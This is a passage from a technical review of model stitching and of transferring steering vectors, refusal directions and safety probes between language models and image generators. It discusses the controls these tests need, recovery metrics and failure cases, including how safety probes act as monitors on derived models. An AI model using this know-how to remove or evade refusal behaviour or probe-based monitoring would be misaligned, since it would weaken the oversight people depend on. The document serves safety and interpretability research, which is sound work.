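Bansal's group stitched only corresponding layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tried every pair of layers among 16 small image classifiers. They found that a layer could replace almost any layer at an earlier relative depth in the receiving network, even one far away, though they had expected it to fit only a few nearby layers. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the stitching layers weren't powerful enough to solve the task alone.

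The group offered two explanations. Later layers might retain more detail about the image than researchers had assumed, or the stitching layer might produce unrealistic activations that happen to give the right answer. To decide between them, the group measured the distance between the stitched activations and the real ones. The distances were usually larger than with direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question.

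Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence for the second explanation in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18 convolutional networks and ten ViT-Ti networks, which are small vision transformers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then compared layers within each network. Under any sensible measure, a layer should be most similar to itself. With task loss matching, this held only 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% of the time in ViT-Ti, while with direct matching and CKA it held every time.

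When the two layers were the same, the fit started from a correct solution, the identity map, which reproduces the original network exactly. Training still moved the stitching layer away from this solution or made another layer look better.

Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell normal activations from abnormal ones, using unrelated images to produce the abnormal examples. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate the activations produced by task loss matching from the real ones, even though the stitched networks were highly accurate. With direct matching, high accuracy went together with normal-looking activations, and accuracy was low when the mapped activations looked abnormal.

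Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can succeed even when the two networks have little in common. They trained one network to recognise plain background colours and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the stitching layer on coloured images that contained no digits. The digit network normally scored 99%, and the stitched network sorted the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried.

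They even stitched without a source model. They drew ten random vectors, one for each of ten classes, and added noise around each to imitate a network's activations. A stitching layer could feed these into the digit network with full accuracy. They also tried a thousand clusters with a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 4–5% when they stitched before either of the first two blocks, 97% before the third, and 100% from the fourth onwards. The network's accuracy on real ImageNet photographs was 76%.

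The same happened across different kinds of data. An ImageNet network stitched into the last layer of a birdsong classifier sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong classifier itself scored 78% on birdsong. Stitches into its earlier layers scored below 78%.

Smith's group attribute these results to clustering. If the source activations form one tight group per class, a linear map only has to send each group to a place where the receiving model gives the desired answer. Its success is unsurprising, because if ten group centres are linearly independent, as ten random vectors in a large space almost certainly are, some matrix sends them to any ten chosen points. When Smith's group added noise until the groups overlapped, accuracy fell.

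In another experiment, they stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a 0 should be classified as a 1. This worked too, especially in later layers. A stitching layer can therefore change the meaning of the representations it passes on and still get a perfect score on the task it was fitted for.

One objection is that the colour, noise and birdsong experiments trained the stitching layer on a task the receiving model had never learned, which Bansal's group did not do. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose such tasks to rule out hidden overlap between the networks. They also ran a test closer to the original method, using digits whose colour always matched their class. A network that had learned only colours could still replace the early layers of one that had learned only shapes.

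Stitching sometimes fails. A network trained to rely on shape reached at most 49% accuracy when stitched into the ordinary ImageNet network, which reaches 76% on its own. Failure is hard to interpret too, because the fit may have missed a better map. Csiszárik's group ran fits from 50 random starting points, and some got stuck in poor solutions, while fits that started from least squares were consistently reliable.

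### Repairs

Direct matching is the simplest repair, and it takes less compute because it needs only recorded activations. Training no longer rewards abnormal activations, but this doesn't guarantee that the receiving model works. When Mai, Zhang and colleagues stitched large vision models in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), direct matching left only tiny errors at the stitch but much larger ones in the final layer, especially when they stitched near the start. The later layers had accumulated or amplified the small mismatches.

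They instead fit the stitching layer so that the receiving model's final activations are correct. This kept errors at the stitch about as small as direct matching did and reduced errors in the final activations. For a stitch after layer 2 of 24, accuracy at classifying satellite images was 51% with this method and 49% with direct matching, but only 25% when they trained the layer on the classification task from a random start. Starting that training from the layer fitted with their method raised the 25% to 52%.

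Mai and colleagues also added a control that any stitching study could use. They inserted the same kind of trainable layer into each unstitched model and trained it the same way. If this improves a model as much as stitching does, the improvement comes from the extra layer. Their stitched models did better than these controls.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, match every layer from the stitch to the one before the output. Let Hₗ be the stitched model's activation at layer l and Rₗ the receiving model's own. Their objective is the average over layers of

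‖Hₗ − Rₗ‖ / ‖Rₗ‖

Dividing the error by the size of the real activation keeps layers with large activations from dominating. For a language model, fitting the map through the later layers takes more compute than matching activations directly, because every step must run those layers, but it penalises errors that they amplify.

### Checking for abnormal activations

Whichever objective a team uses, it can check whether the mapped activations look like ones the receiving model normally produces. The detectors in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* are thorough but require a lot of compute. The study trained 130 of them and used more than 1.5 years of GPU time in total, although much of that went to other parts of the work.

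A simpler statistical check may be enough to catch gross failures. Take the k principal directions of the receiving model's real activations, with variance λᵢ along direction i. For a mapped activation whose deviation from the real average along that direction is pᵢ, compute

d² = Σᵢ pᵢ² / λᵢ

Real activations average about k on this measure. If mapped activations average 20k, the receiving model is getting inputs far outside its usual range. A low average is also a warning sign, because least-squares maps predict values too close to the mean. For example, a map with an R² of 0.5 in every direction would average about k/2. The edit's direction belongs in the check too, because it may not be among those with the most variance.

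A team should run this check before adding the steering vector, because steering deliberately changes activations and may itself push them outside the normal range. A stitching layer must pass, but passing is only weak evidence that it maps activations correctly. For example, a layer that sent every 0 to where the receiving model puts its 1s could produce normal activations for the wrong digit. Only comparing the two models' activations on the same input, as direct matching does, would reveal the swap.

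### Testing what the source model ignores

Even direct matching can mislead when two cues always occur together. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with a few added pixels whose colour indicated the class. The second network relied on the pixels and was barely better than chance without them. Yet when they stitched it into the first, using photographs with the pixels, every objective showed high similarity in the deep layers. In those images, the pixel colour predicts the class and so also predicts the other network's activations.

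Their repair fits the stitching layer on new images that produce nearly the same activations in the source model as the training images do. To make each one, they start from random noise and adjust it until the source model's activation at the stitch nearly equals its activation on the original image. The fitting target is the receiving model's own response to each new image. They then test the stitched model on the ordinary images.

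Suppose the source model responds only to colour and the receiving model only to shape. A photograph of a cat with a red pixel might yield a noisy image that has the red pixel but no cat. The source model responds to both images in the same way, but the receiving model doesn't. The target for the noisy image is then the receiving model's response to noise rather than to a cat, and a stitching layer fitted on such targets fails on real photographs. If both models are insensitive to the same features, using the new images makes little difference and the stitch still works.

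The target has to come from the receiving model. When the group used the original labels instead, the noisy image was still labeled a cat, so the test couldn't detect any difference.

With this method, the apparent similarity between the ordinary classifier and the pixel-based one dropped to chance. Networks that differed only in their starting point stayed much more similar. The researchers also added revealing pixels to the images used for fitting, although neither network had seen them in training. Ordinary stitching used these pixels under every objective, including direct matching. The new method greatly reduced this effect, often to nearly zero.

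The new test also overturned an earlier result from ordinary stitching, which had suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial images (images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes) are compatible with networks without this training. The new test showed differences between the two kinds of network, and pairs of resistant networks were the most similar.

No single objective was best with this method. In ViT-Tiny, direct matching was the most effective at preventing the stitch from using new cues. In transformers generally, fitting to the receiving model's outputs gave the highest similarity but allowed the stitch to use more of those cues. No independent measure of true similarity exists to check the results against, so support for the method depends on how sensibly it behaves in examples like these.

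### What carries over to language models

Nearly all the evidence of failure comes from image classifiers, most of them with ten classes, so the specific percentages shouldn't be applied to language models. Predicting the next token means choosing among tens of thousands of options in varied contexts, which restricts a stitching layer far more than sorting ten clusters does. The Gemma results also show that an affine stitch between language models can be visibly imperfect.

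Most maps that researchers have used to carry edits between language models come from direct matching or something close to it, so they avoid the worst problem with task loss matching. The problem returns if a team trains the map until the carried vector causes refusal. A flexible map could then build the receiving model's own refusal vector, as described earlier, even from a vector unrelated to refusal in the source model.

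Direct matching may also be less reliable in transformers. Balogh and Jelasity used the accuracy of directly matched stitches to look for corresponding layers in separately trained networks. This method found the right layer 66% of the time in ResNet-18 but only 12% in ViT-Ti, where guessing would give about 8%. CKA's success rate also fell, from 96% to 35%. Vision transformers differ from language models in many ways, but they resemble them more than convolutional networks do, so these results are another reason to test several pairs of layers.

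The problem with averages applies to every type of model. Suppose a stitched model makes a severe error on the one token in 10,000 that determines whether it refuses, adding 5 to the loss on that token. Its average loss would rise by only 0.0005, too little to notice next to Gemma's 2.36. Measuring the loss separately on the first tokens of replies to harmful requests would reveal such an error.

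Invariance-aware stitching is harder to adapt to text. Text consists of separate tokens, so researchers can't gradually adjust a prompt as they can an image. They could instead adjust the vectors that represent the tokens, or search for real prompts that the source model represents almost identically. For a refusal edit, the most useful pair would be a harmful and a harmless request whose representations are nearly the same in the source model but clearly different in the receiving model. An affine map from that source layer could separate such a pair only by greatly magnifying the small difference between them, along with any noise in the same direction.

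## Testing the carried edit in the receiving model

A stitching test runs the receiving model on mapped activations, usually without the edit. To find out whether a carried refusal vector causes refusal, a team has to add it to the receiving model and count refusals. The team also has to compare that count with the results of the native edit, to see how large an effect was possible, and of control directions, to see how much of the effect would come from adding any vector of that size.

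### Recovery

Recovery is the share of the native edit's effect that the carried edit reproduces:

recovery = (carried − baseline) / (native − baseline)

Recovery is the increase in how often the receiving model shows the target behaviour with the carried edit, divided by the increase with the native edit. Both increases are measured from the rate with no edit. Suppose a model refuses 2% of test prompts with no edit, 92% with the native refusal vector and 50% with the carried one. Recovery is then 48/90, or 53%.

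Suppose a random direction of the same length produces 45% refusals. By the same formula, its recovery is 43/90, or 48%, although it has nothing to do with refusal. Only 5 points of the carried vector's 48-point increase are specific to its direction. A fairer summary replaces the baseline with the random direction's 45%, which gives (50 − 45)/(92 − 45), or about 11%. This adjusted figure assumes that the general effect of adding a vector and the specific effect of its direction add up, so it is best to report all four rates alongside it.

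Even those 5 points could be due to chance. With 100 prompts per condition, the standard error of the difference between 50% and 45% is about 7 points. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take about 800 prompts per condition, or somewhat fewer if the team runs both edits on the same prompts and compares the results prompt by prompt.

The ratio is unreliable when the native edit is weak. If the native vector raises refusals only from 2% to 5%, a carried vector that reaches 8% has a recovery of 200%, but with 100 prompts those gains are only three and six extra refusals. The French vector carried between the two Gemma models would have a recovery of over 700%, because the native one barely worked. If the native edit has no clear effect, the team should fix it before measuring recovery.

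The ratio is also uninformative when both vectors score near the maximum. If both produce 99% refusals at the chosen strength, recovery is about 100%, even if the carried vector needs three times the native vector's strength to reach 50%. Testing several strengths reveals this difference. *SharedSAE* (2026), which steered 12 features shared by several models, describes cross-model steering as "a trade-off curve rather than a single success rate". The team should choose the strength on separate prompts and do the same for the controls. Otherwise the carried vector has more chances than the controls to do well by luck.

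### What each control rules out

| Control | What it means if the control works as well as the carried edit |
|---|---|
| Random direction | Any push of that length changes the behaviour |
| Orthogonal direction | The same, and chance overlap with the carried direction can't explain it |
| Wrong-layer direction | It didn't matter which layer the direction came from |
| Wrong-source direction | It didn't matter which model the direction came from |
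| Random source direction sent through the map | The map turns most inputs into something that works |
| Map fitted on shuffled pairs | Matching the two models' activations prompt by prompt added nothing |
| No map | The map was unnecessary |

The random and orthogonal controls are nearly the same test. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so making it exactly orthogonal hardly changes it. Testing several random directions is more informative than testing one random direction and one orthogonal direction.

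Both controls are also rather easy to beat. A random direction spreads its length evenly over thousands of dimensions, and activations hardly vary in most of them. A mapped direction is a combination of activations that the receiving model produced, so it is more likely to affect the later layers whatever it represents. A random source direction sent through the same map is a fairer control because it has the same advantage.

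A still closer match to the edit is a direction built the same way, but from labels unrelated to safety. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built 38 such directions by subtracting the average activations of one group of prompts from those of another. One grouping separated prompts that begin with "How" from the rest. He used them to study how directions rotate during training, but directions like these would work equally well as steering controls.

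Shuffling the pairs tests the map. The team matches each source activation with the receiving model's activation on a different prompt, refits the map and carries the same vector through it. The new map contains no information about how the models correspond, but if many of the fitting prompts are harmful, it may still produce part of the native refusal direction by chance, with either sign. A single shuffle could therefore mislead in either direction, so the team looks at the spread over many shuffles.

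The wrong-layer and wrong-source controls are harder to interpret because a refusal direction from a neighbouring layer, or from a third model, may also contain information about refusal. If it works as well as the carried edit, the choice of layer or source did not matter, but the effect may still be specific to refusal.

When the two models' activations have the same length, copying the vector without a map is a control that takes almost no effort. It matters most when one model is derived from the other.

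### High recovery without specificity

Syed's experiment on models fine-tuned to write insecure code shows why these controls are needed. Subtracting the direction carried from Qwen to Llama cut the number of answers with unwanted code by 46. Subtracting Llama's own direction cut it by 51, so the carried direction recovered about 90% of the effect.

The table covers the six of twelve pairs in which the carried direction clearly reduced the fault. In the other six, it changed at most one answer. The reductions are numbers of answers out of 115, and recovery is approximate because the baselines differed slightly between runs. Syed counted a control as failed if it achieved at least half of the carried direction's reduction. The last three columns show which controls failed.

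| Source → receiving | Native reduction | Carried reduction | Recovery | Random reached half? | Orthogonal reached half? | Wrong layer or source reached half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma → Qwen | 38 | 43 | 113% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qwen → Llama | 51 | 46 | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen → Ministral | 38 | 25 | 66% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemma → Ministral | 38 | 20 | 53% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
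| Gemma → Llama | 51 | 23 | 45% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministral → Llama | 51 | 13 | 25% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to the abstract, random and orthogonal directions "perform comparably", and according to the main text, the carried directions fail all the specificity tests. The results in the control table are slightly more favorable to the carried directions. Controls achieved at least half of the carried direction's reduction in 16 of 18 comparisons, but the orthogonal direction fell short of half in the pair with the highest recovery. The table doesn't give the size of the controls' effects. A control that achieved exactly half of the reduction would leave the other half specific to the carried direction, so the results don't rule out a specific effect. They do show that a recovery of 90% can be compatible with a largely general effect.

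The native directions did much better on the same tests. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and orthogonal pushes of the same length as the native direction changed at most 2 of the 115 answers. But in Llama, a random push of the same length as the direction mapped from Qwen must have removed at least 23 faulty answers. The model and layer were the same, so the most likely difference is length. Syed kept the mapped vectors at the length the ridge map produced and matched the controls to it. If the mapped vectors were much longer than the native ones, they may have just disrupted the model, and shorter ones might have passed. Rescaling the mapped vectors to the native length would test this.

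In Gemma, a random direction failed the native edit's control test with one random seed and passed with three others, which is a good reason to run the test with more than one seed.

A disruptive push can also easily suppress a behaviour. Code appears in an answer only if the model carries out a particular habit, which many kinds of disturbance can break. Producing a behaviour is harder. When Syed added the native directions to models without the insecure-code training, faulty answers rose from 4 to 14 in Qwen and didn't rise in the other three. A vector meant to cause refusal has to produce a behaviour, which may be why control directions did almost nothing in the refusal experiments of Armstrong and colleagues.

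Syed also could not have predicted the effects from how well a carried direction separated faulty activations from normal ones. The two largest reductions came from model pairs where the direction separated them with 77% accuracy. The direction carried from Ministral to Qwen reached 85% accuracy but changed only one answer.

Syed didn't test a random source direction passed through the map or a map fitted on shuffled pairs. Either control could have shown whether the ridge maps sent many different inputs towards the same sensitive directions.

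### Safety steering in image generators

The evidence for a specific effect is better in image generation. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) computed a safety direction in a language model from 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair described nearly the same scene with and without something unsafe, such as a bloodied corpse in place of a man lying still. They carried the direction into the text encoders of image generators, which turn prompts into activations for the image model. They fitted the maps on 27,000 harmless captions and encyclopedia passages, without using any unsafe prompts from the receiving side.

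They then generated images from 4,703 risky prompts and measured the share that either of two detectors flagged as unsafe. The table gives the results for a direction carried from Llama-3.1-8B with ridge regression. The two recovery columns show the result of applying the formula above to these rates.

| Generator | No edit | Native | Carried | Random | Recovery, carried | Recovery, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
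| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 28.1% | 89% | 12% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 29.9% | 85% | −7% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 22.2% | 96% | 73% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 17.1% | 93% | 62% |

Recovery is nearly the same in all four generators, but a random direction achieves anywhere from none to almost three quarters of it. In the two Flux models, almost all of the effect depends on which direction is used. In Qwen-Image, which has the highest recovery, the carried direction recovers only 5 percentage points more than a random one. With this many prompts, that gap is much too large to be sampling noise, but another random direction might have done better or worse.

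Random directions had large effects in the two generators whose text encoders are language models and little effect in the two that use an older kind of encoder, but four generators are too few to establish a pattern. The result also depends on the prompts. On a second set of 1,000 prompts, designed to get past safeguards, the random direction's recovery fell from 73% to 29% in Qwen-Image and rose to 74% in Z-Image-Turbo.

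Poppi and colleagues also tried Procrustes maps, which gave recoveries of 121% to 142% with Llama as the source. A recovery above 100% may only mean that the carried edit is stronger than the native one. In Z-Image-Turbo, the Procrustes version left just 0.2% of images flagged, but image quality was far worse than with the native edit.

Poppi and colleagues also tested a baseline that needs neither a map nor unsafe prompts. They put the names of the six safety categories into one string, ran it through the receiving encoder and steered with the result. This recovered 71% of the native effect in Flux1-Schnell and 56% in Flux1-Dev, but almost nothing in the other two models. When a simple method like this works, a carried edit needs to beat it to justify the extra effort.

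The group extended the test to a video generator, Wan2.2, where carried directions also reduced unsafe output. These results are encouraging for carrying a safety edit with a map fitted only on harmless data. But they come from mean-pooled text representations and from suppressing visible content, so they don't show that a carried vector can make a chat model refuse.

### From similarity to retrieval to behaviour

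Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, ran all three kinds of test (similarity, retrieval and an effect on generated text) on the same models. He set the success criteria for the retrieval and text tests beforehand. The models were Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base, whose encoder reads text in both directions instead of only left to right.

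The similarity scores for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 conflicted. The overlap in nearest neighbours was 0.18 to 0.30 at middle layers, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for untrained copies, so by this measure training had made the models more alike. CKA showed the opposite, at 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models and about 0.81 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large activation entries.

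For the retrieval test, he trained a small neural network to map activations between models. On 20 new questions, he counted how often a mapped activation's nearest neighbour came from the same question. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

The last test used only the three left-to-right models. Cárdenas Piepereit gave the receiving model the bare prompt "Answer:", so it never saw a question, and replaced the activation at the prompt's last position, in a middle layer, with the mapped activation for a question. The model then wrote 25 tokens, and he checked whether the activations for this text were closest to those for the right question. As a control, he sent the activation for a different question through the same map. This is a strong control because the map, the position and the kind of activation stay the same and only the content changes.

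| Source → receiving | Retrieval | Text matches the question | Text matches, wrong question injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → FLAN-T5 | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Retrieval was about equally good in the first three pairs, but only one of them showed any effect on behaviour, and it wasn't the pair with the best retrieval. Untrained maps retrieved 5–15%, so the trained maps had learned a real correspondence between the models, but that was not enough to change what Mistral wrote.

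The samples are small. The 45% retrieval rate is 9 questions out of 20, with a 95% interval from 25% to 65%. The positive result on behaviour is 7 successes in 30 trials, with an interval from 10% to 40%. Its p-value, corrected for testing three pairs, is 0.047, and with one fewer success it would have been about 0.09. The 30 trials used only 10 questions, three times each, so they weren't fully independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

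Even the successes transferred only a rough topic. Given the activation for a question about the square of 9, Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. The activation for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. A safety edit that transferred this loosely could make the model refuse everything on a sensitive subject.

The failures in Mistral are hard to interpret because all 180 runs injected a mapped activation, and none injected Mistral's own activation for the question as a native reference. If Mistral's own activation would also have had no effect at that layer and position, the map didn't cause the failures. Cárdenas Piepereit lists other possible causes, including the choice of layer, the model's lack of instruction training and the 4-bit compression he used to fit it into memory. Without a measured native effect, nobody can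 calculate recovery for any of the three pairs, including the successful one.

### When nothing happens

The same gap affects a null result for reasoning behaviours. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) searched the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for directions linked to six behaviours, such as changing strategy, expressing doubt and checking a result. They carried the directions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a map based on nearest neighbours among paired tokens.

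In the receiving model, five of the six carried directions had almost no correlation (−0.05 to 0.03) with how often the behaviour occurred. The sixth, for breaking a problem into parts, reached 0.16, but it also correlated with how hard the problem was. The group then steered with four of the directions at nine strengths. Changing the strength had no consistent effect on accuracy, reasoning length or how often the behaviours occurred.

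Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that such directions don't transfer as controls between models, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that these directions didn't work through this map. They don't report whether the directions changed the behaviours in the source model, so the directions may have been poor steering vectors from the start. The nearest-neighbour map is also cruder than a least-squares fit.

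Another direction in the same study had this problem, which gives some reason to suspect it here. A probe could read the difficulty of programming problems from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's activations. When the group steered the model along the probe's direction, the average length of its reasoning stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens at every strength, and random and orthogonal directions gave the same range. Removing the direction also didn't change the link between difficulty and the path of the activations. Even a perfect map could not have made this direction a useful edit in another model, so tests in the source model need controls too.

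### Information that a model contains but hardly uses

A direction can lose its effect even within the same model. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examined a direction for the authority of a source, which can influence whether a model relies on a document or its own memory. The study applied the direction found on questions about states to questions about countries, and vice versa. The transferred direction worked almost perfectly as a probe, with an AUC of at least 0.995, but had a negligible effect as an intervention at all 28 layers. The test used no cross-model map, so a mapping error can't explain the difference.

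Usama and Chang (2026) report a similar gap between models in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They ran language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to make the same prediction for another model. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 55% when they shuffled the labels.

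Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the probe relied on most and checked how many answers changed. Only 1.5% did, or 5.5% on problems that most of the models could solve. Switching off the most influential attention head changed between 20% and 63% of answers in six of the models, which shows that their answers could be changed. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it to produce their answers.

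The finding fits the other studies, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the carried probe added only about 3 percentage points, and there may have been little shared information to begin with. A model could also represent how likely it is to be right without using that representation to choose its answer. For refusal, by contrast, many experiments have shown that a direction controls the behaviour in the source model, but it is still uncertain whether the mapped direction controls it in the receiving model.

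Usama and Chang also found that models agree much less in the layers after the point where a probe can first predict correctness. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A steering vector affects the output through the later layers, so similarity at the layer where the team adds it is weak evidence of what the vector will do there. As in Cárdenas Piepereit's experiment, untrained models had a higher CKA with each other than trained ones did (0.864 compared with 0.612).

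### Models that share a base

The no-map control matters most when developers have trained the receiving model from the source model. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat version and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by training the base model on text from its larger R1 model.

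The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

A probe can still separate safe from unsafe prompts after the safety direction rotates, partly because it measures activations along only one direction. If the safety direction rotates towards directions in which prompts hardly differ, the probe's ranking of prompts stays much the same. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of the possible separation between safe and unsafe prompts after the rotations, whereas a simple model that treats the two groups as round clouds predicts 82–86%.

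When two models are related, a carried edit is evidence that the map is useful only if it works better than the same edit copied directly. For example, if a probe carried through a map between one of these base models and its successor gets an AUC of 0.90, that doesn't show the map helped, because copying the probe would have worked just as well.

Tsatsos didn't test steering, so the result may not extend to it. A copied steering vector that is 30 degrees off still has 87% of its length along the successor's own direction, so it might well cause refusals. It also has a perpendicular component half as long as the vector, which could change other behaviour.

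A monitor can also behave differently on the receiving model even when its AUC is stable. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models.

Probes should also be compared with a control classifier that uses only the prompt's text. On prompts written so that alarming words appear in both groups, the best such classifier had an AUC of 0.73, well below the probes. On the prompts from other sources, its AUC was 0.64, only 0.03 below that of the weakest probe. If a carried probe does no better than a text-only classifier, its score is not evidence that it detects anything in the receiving model's activations beyond what could be inferred from the prompt's wording.

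### Fitting the map on causal swaps

All the tests so far fit a map first and then check its effect on behaviour. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses the effect on behaviour to fit the map. It learns a rotation for each model that puts the information the model's behaviour depends on into the first few coordinates. To do this, it swaps those coordinates between the models and adjusts the rotations until the swap has the right effect.

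Let h_S be the source model's activation on one input and h_R the receiving model's activation on a different input, both written as columns. Q_S and Q_R are the two rotations, each of which may include an overall scale factor. D is a matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. The activation after the swap is

h_R′ = Q_R⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_R h_R + D Q_S h_S]

Inside the brackets, the first term keeps the receiving model's values in all but the k shared coordinates, and the second fills those k coordinates from the source model. Q_R⁻¹ then rotates the result back into the receiving model's original coordinates.

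Suppose two models count objects, and each activation has two numbers. In the source model, the first number is the count and the second is an unrelated detail. The receiving model's activations are the same but rotated by a quarter turn, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The receiving model's input has 5 objects and detail 2, so its activation is (−2, 5). The source model's input has 3 objects and detail 7, so its activation is (3, 7). Undoing the quarter turn changes (−2, 5) to (5, 2), swapping in the source's count gives (3, 2), and rotating back gives (−2, 3). If the rotations are right, the receiving model now counts 3 objects and its detail is still 2. Ordinary stitching would replace the whole activation with (−7, 3), which would also change the detail to 7.

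Training compares the receiving model's output after each swap with the output it should give, here a count of 3. It also includes swaps in the opposite direction and swaps between two inputs to the same model. The swaps within a model encourage the rotations to keep irrelevant information out of the shared coordinates. The score is accuracy on new swaps. For swaps between models, Grant reports the lower of the two directions' scores.

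Swapping is a stricter test than task loss matching, because a stitching layer can draw on information that the source model contains but doesn't use. In Grant's counting networks, a stitching layer worked almost perfectly with only two dimensions, whereas swaps needed about four.

The method's results can also differ from CKA's for a good reason. Grant compared recurrent networks, which store a running count, with small transformers, which recompute the count at each step. Their activations looked fairly similar under CKA, but swaps between them mostly failed, as they should, because changing the stored activation doesn't change a count that the transformer is about to recompute. A steering vector added at one position could fail in the same way if the receiving model keeps recomputing the property from the original prompt.

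In a test closer to safety work, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write either toxic or non-toxic text. Swaps between two toxic models worked better than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one. For non-toxic models, the kind of partner made no significant difference. This suggests a way to compare a suspect model with a known bad one, but the test covered only one case, with three copies of each kind of model.

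Most of the other experiments used counting tasks and networks with activations of only 128 numbers, so the method may not find a clean set of coordinates for refusal in a large chat model. Grant also warns that the method isn't guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity. Because the fit rewards correct behaviour, it could settle on coordinates that can force a refusal but play no part in the model's normal refusals. Restricting the fit to rotations limits which coordinates it can choose, but doesn't rule this out.

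To carry a steering vector v with the fitted rotations, a team would compute Q_R⁻¹DQ_Sv. But fitting the rotations for refusal requires running the receiving model on harmful and harmless requests, which would be enough to build a native vector. The method is therefore more useful for testing whether two models represent refusal in an exchangeable form than for saving work. A variant that Grant developed for comparisons with brain recordings could make that test more reliable. It penalizes differences between a swapped activation and a real one recorded on an input that already has the desired content, which discourages solutions that rely on activations the model would never produce.

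## Fitting the map on the data where the edit acts

A map can learn how two models' activations correspond only along directions in which the activations vary across its fitting prompts. Armstrong and colleagues measured this effect by transferring the same edits between the same models through maps fitted on different prompts. Maps fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54% of the native refusal effect on average. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fit raised recovery to 102%.

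### The same edit through different maps

The study used 11 chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Pairing each model with every other in both directions gives 110 pairs. For each pair, the group scaled both models' last-token activations to length 1 and fitted a ridge map without labels. The general fitting set had 5,400 ordinary questions, 600 from each of nine domains, including arithmetic, law and programming.

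The group used these maps to transfer three tools between models. The first was a refusal vector, the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They added the mapped vector to each receiving model, at the strength already set with that model's own refusal vector, and counted how many of 64 new harmless prompts the model refused.

The correctness direction scores candidate answers to multiple-choice questions. The group built it from 50 labelled questions by subtracting the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. They tested it on ARC, a set of science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. Recovery here is the share of the native direction's gain over choosing the model's most probable answer. The last tool was a sentiment probe built from 100 labelled film reviews.

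The group used a model as a receiving model only if its native tool worked. Mistral-7B refused just 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, so they excluded it from this role for refusal, leaving 100 pairs. They repeated the main experiments with five random seeds, each time redrawing the prompts for the tools, the maps and the controls. The table gives average recovery with 95% intervals. The last column instead gives the carried probe's accuracy minus the native probe's, in percentage points.

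| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% [0, 3] | −66% [−95, −34] | 15% [3, 24] | −32.0 [−36.3, −28.0] |
| Ordinary questions | 54% [37, 70] | 16% [−23, 46] | 77% [69, 85] | −7.8 [−13.4, −2.6] |
| Ordinary questions and a few task prompts | 102% [99, 107] | 43% [8, 69] | 90% [87, 93] | −4.1 [−8.2, −1.0] |
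| Ordinary questions and many task prompts | 102% [99, 106] | 88% [66, 101] | 98% [97, 100] | +0.2 [−0.8, 1.3] |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% [80, 96] | 73% [41, 93] | 82% [79, 86] | −0.9 [−4.7, 2.4] |

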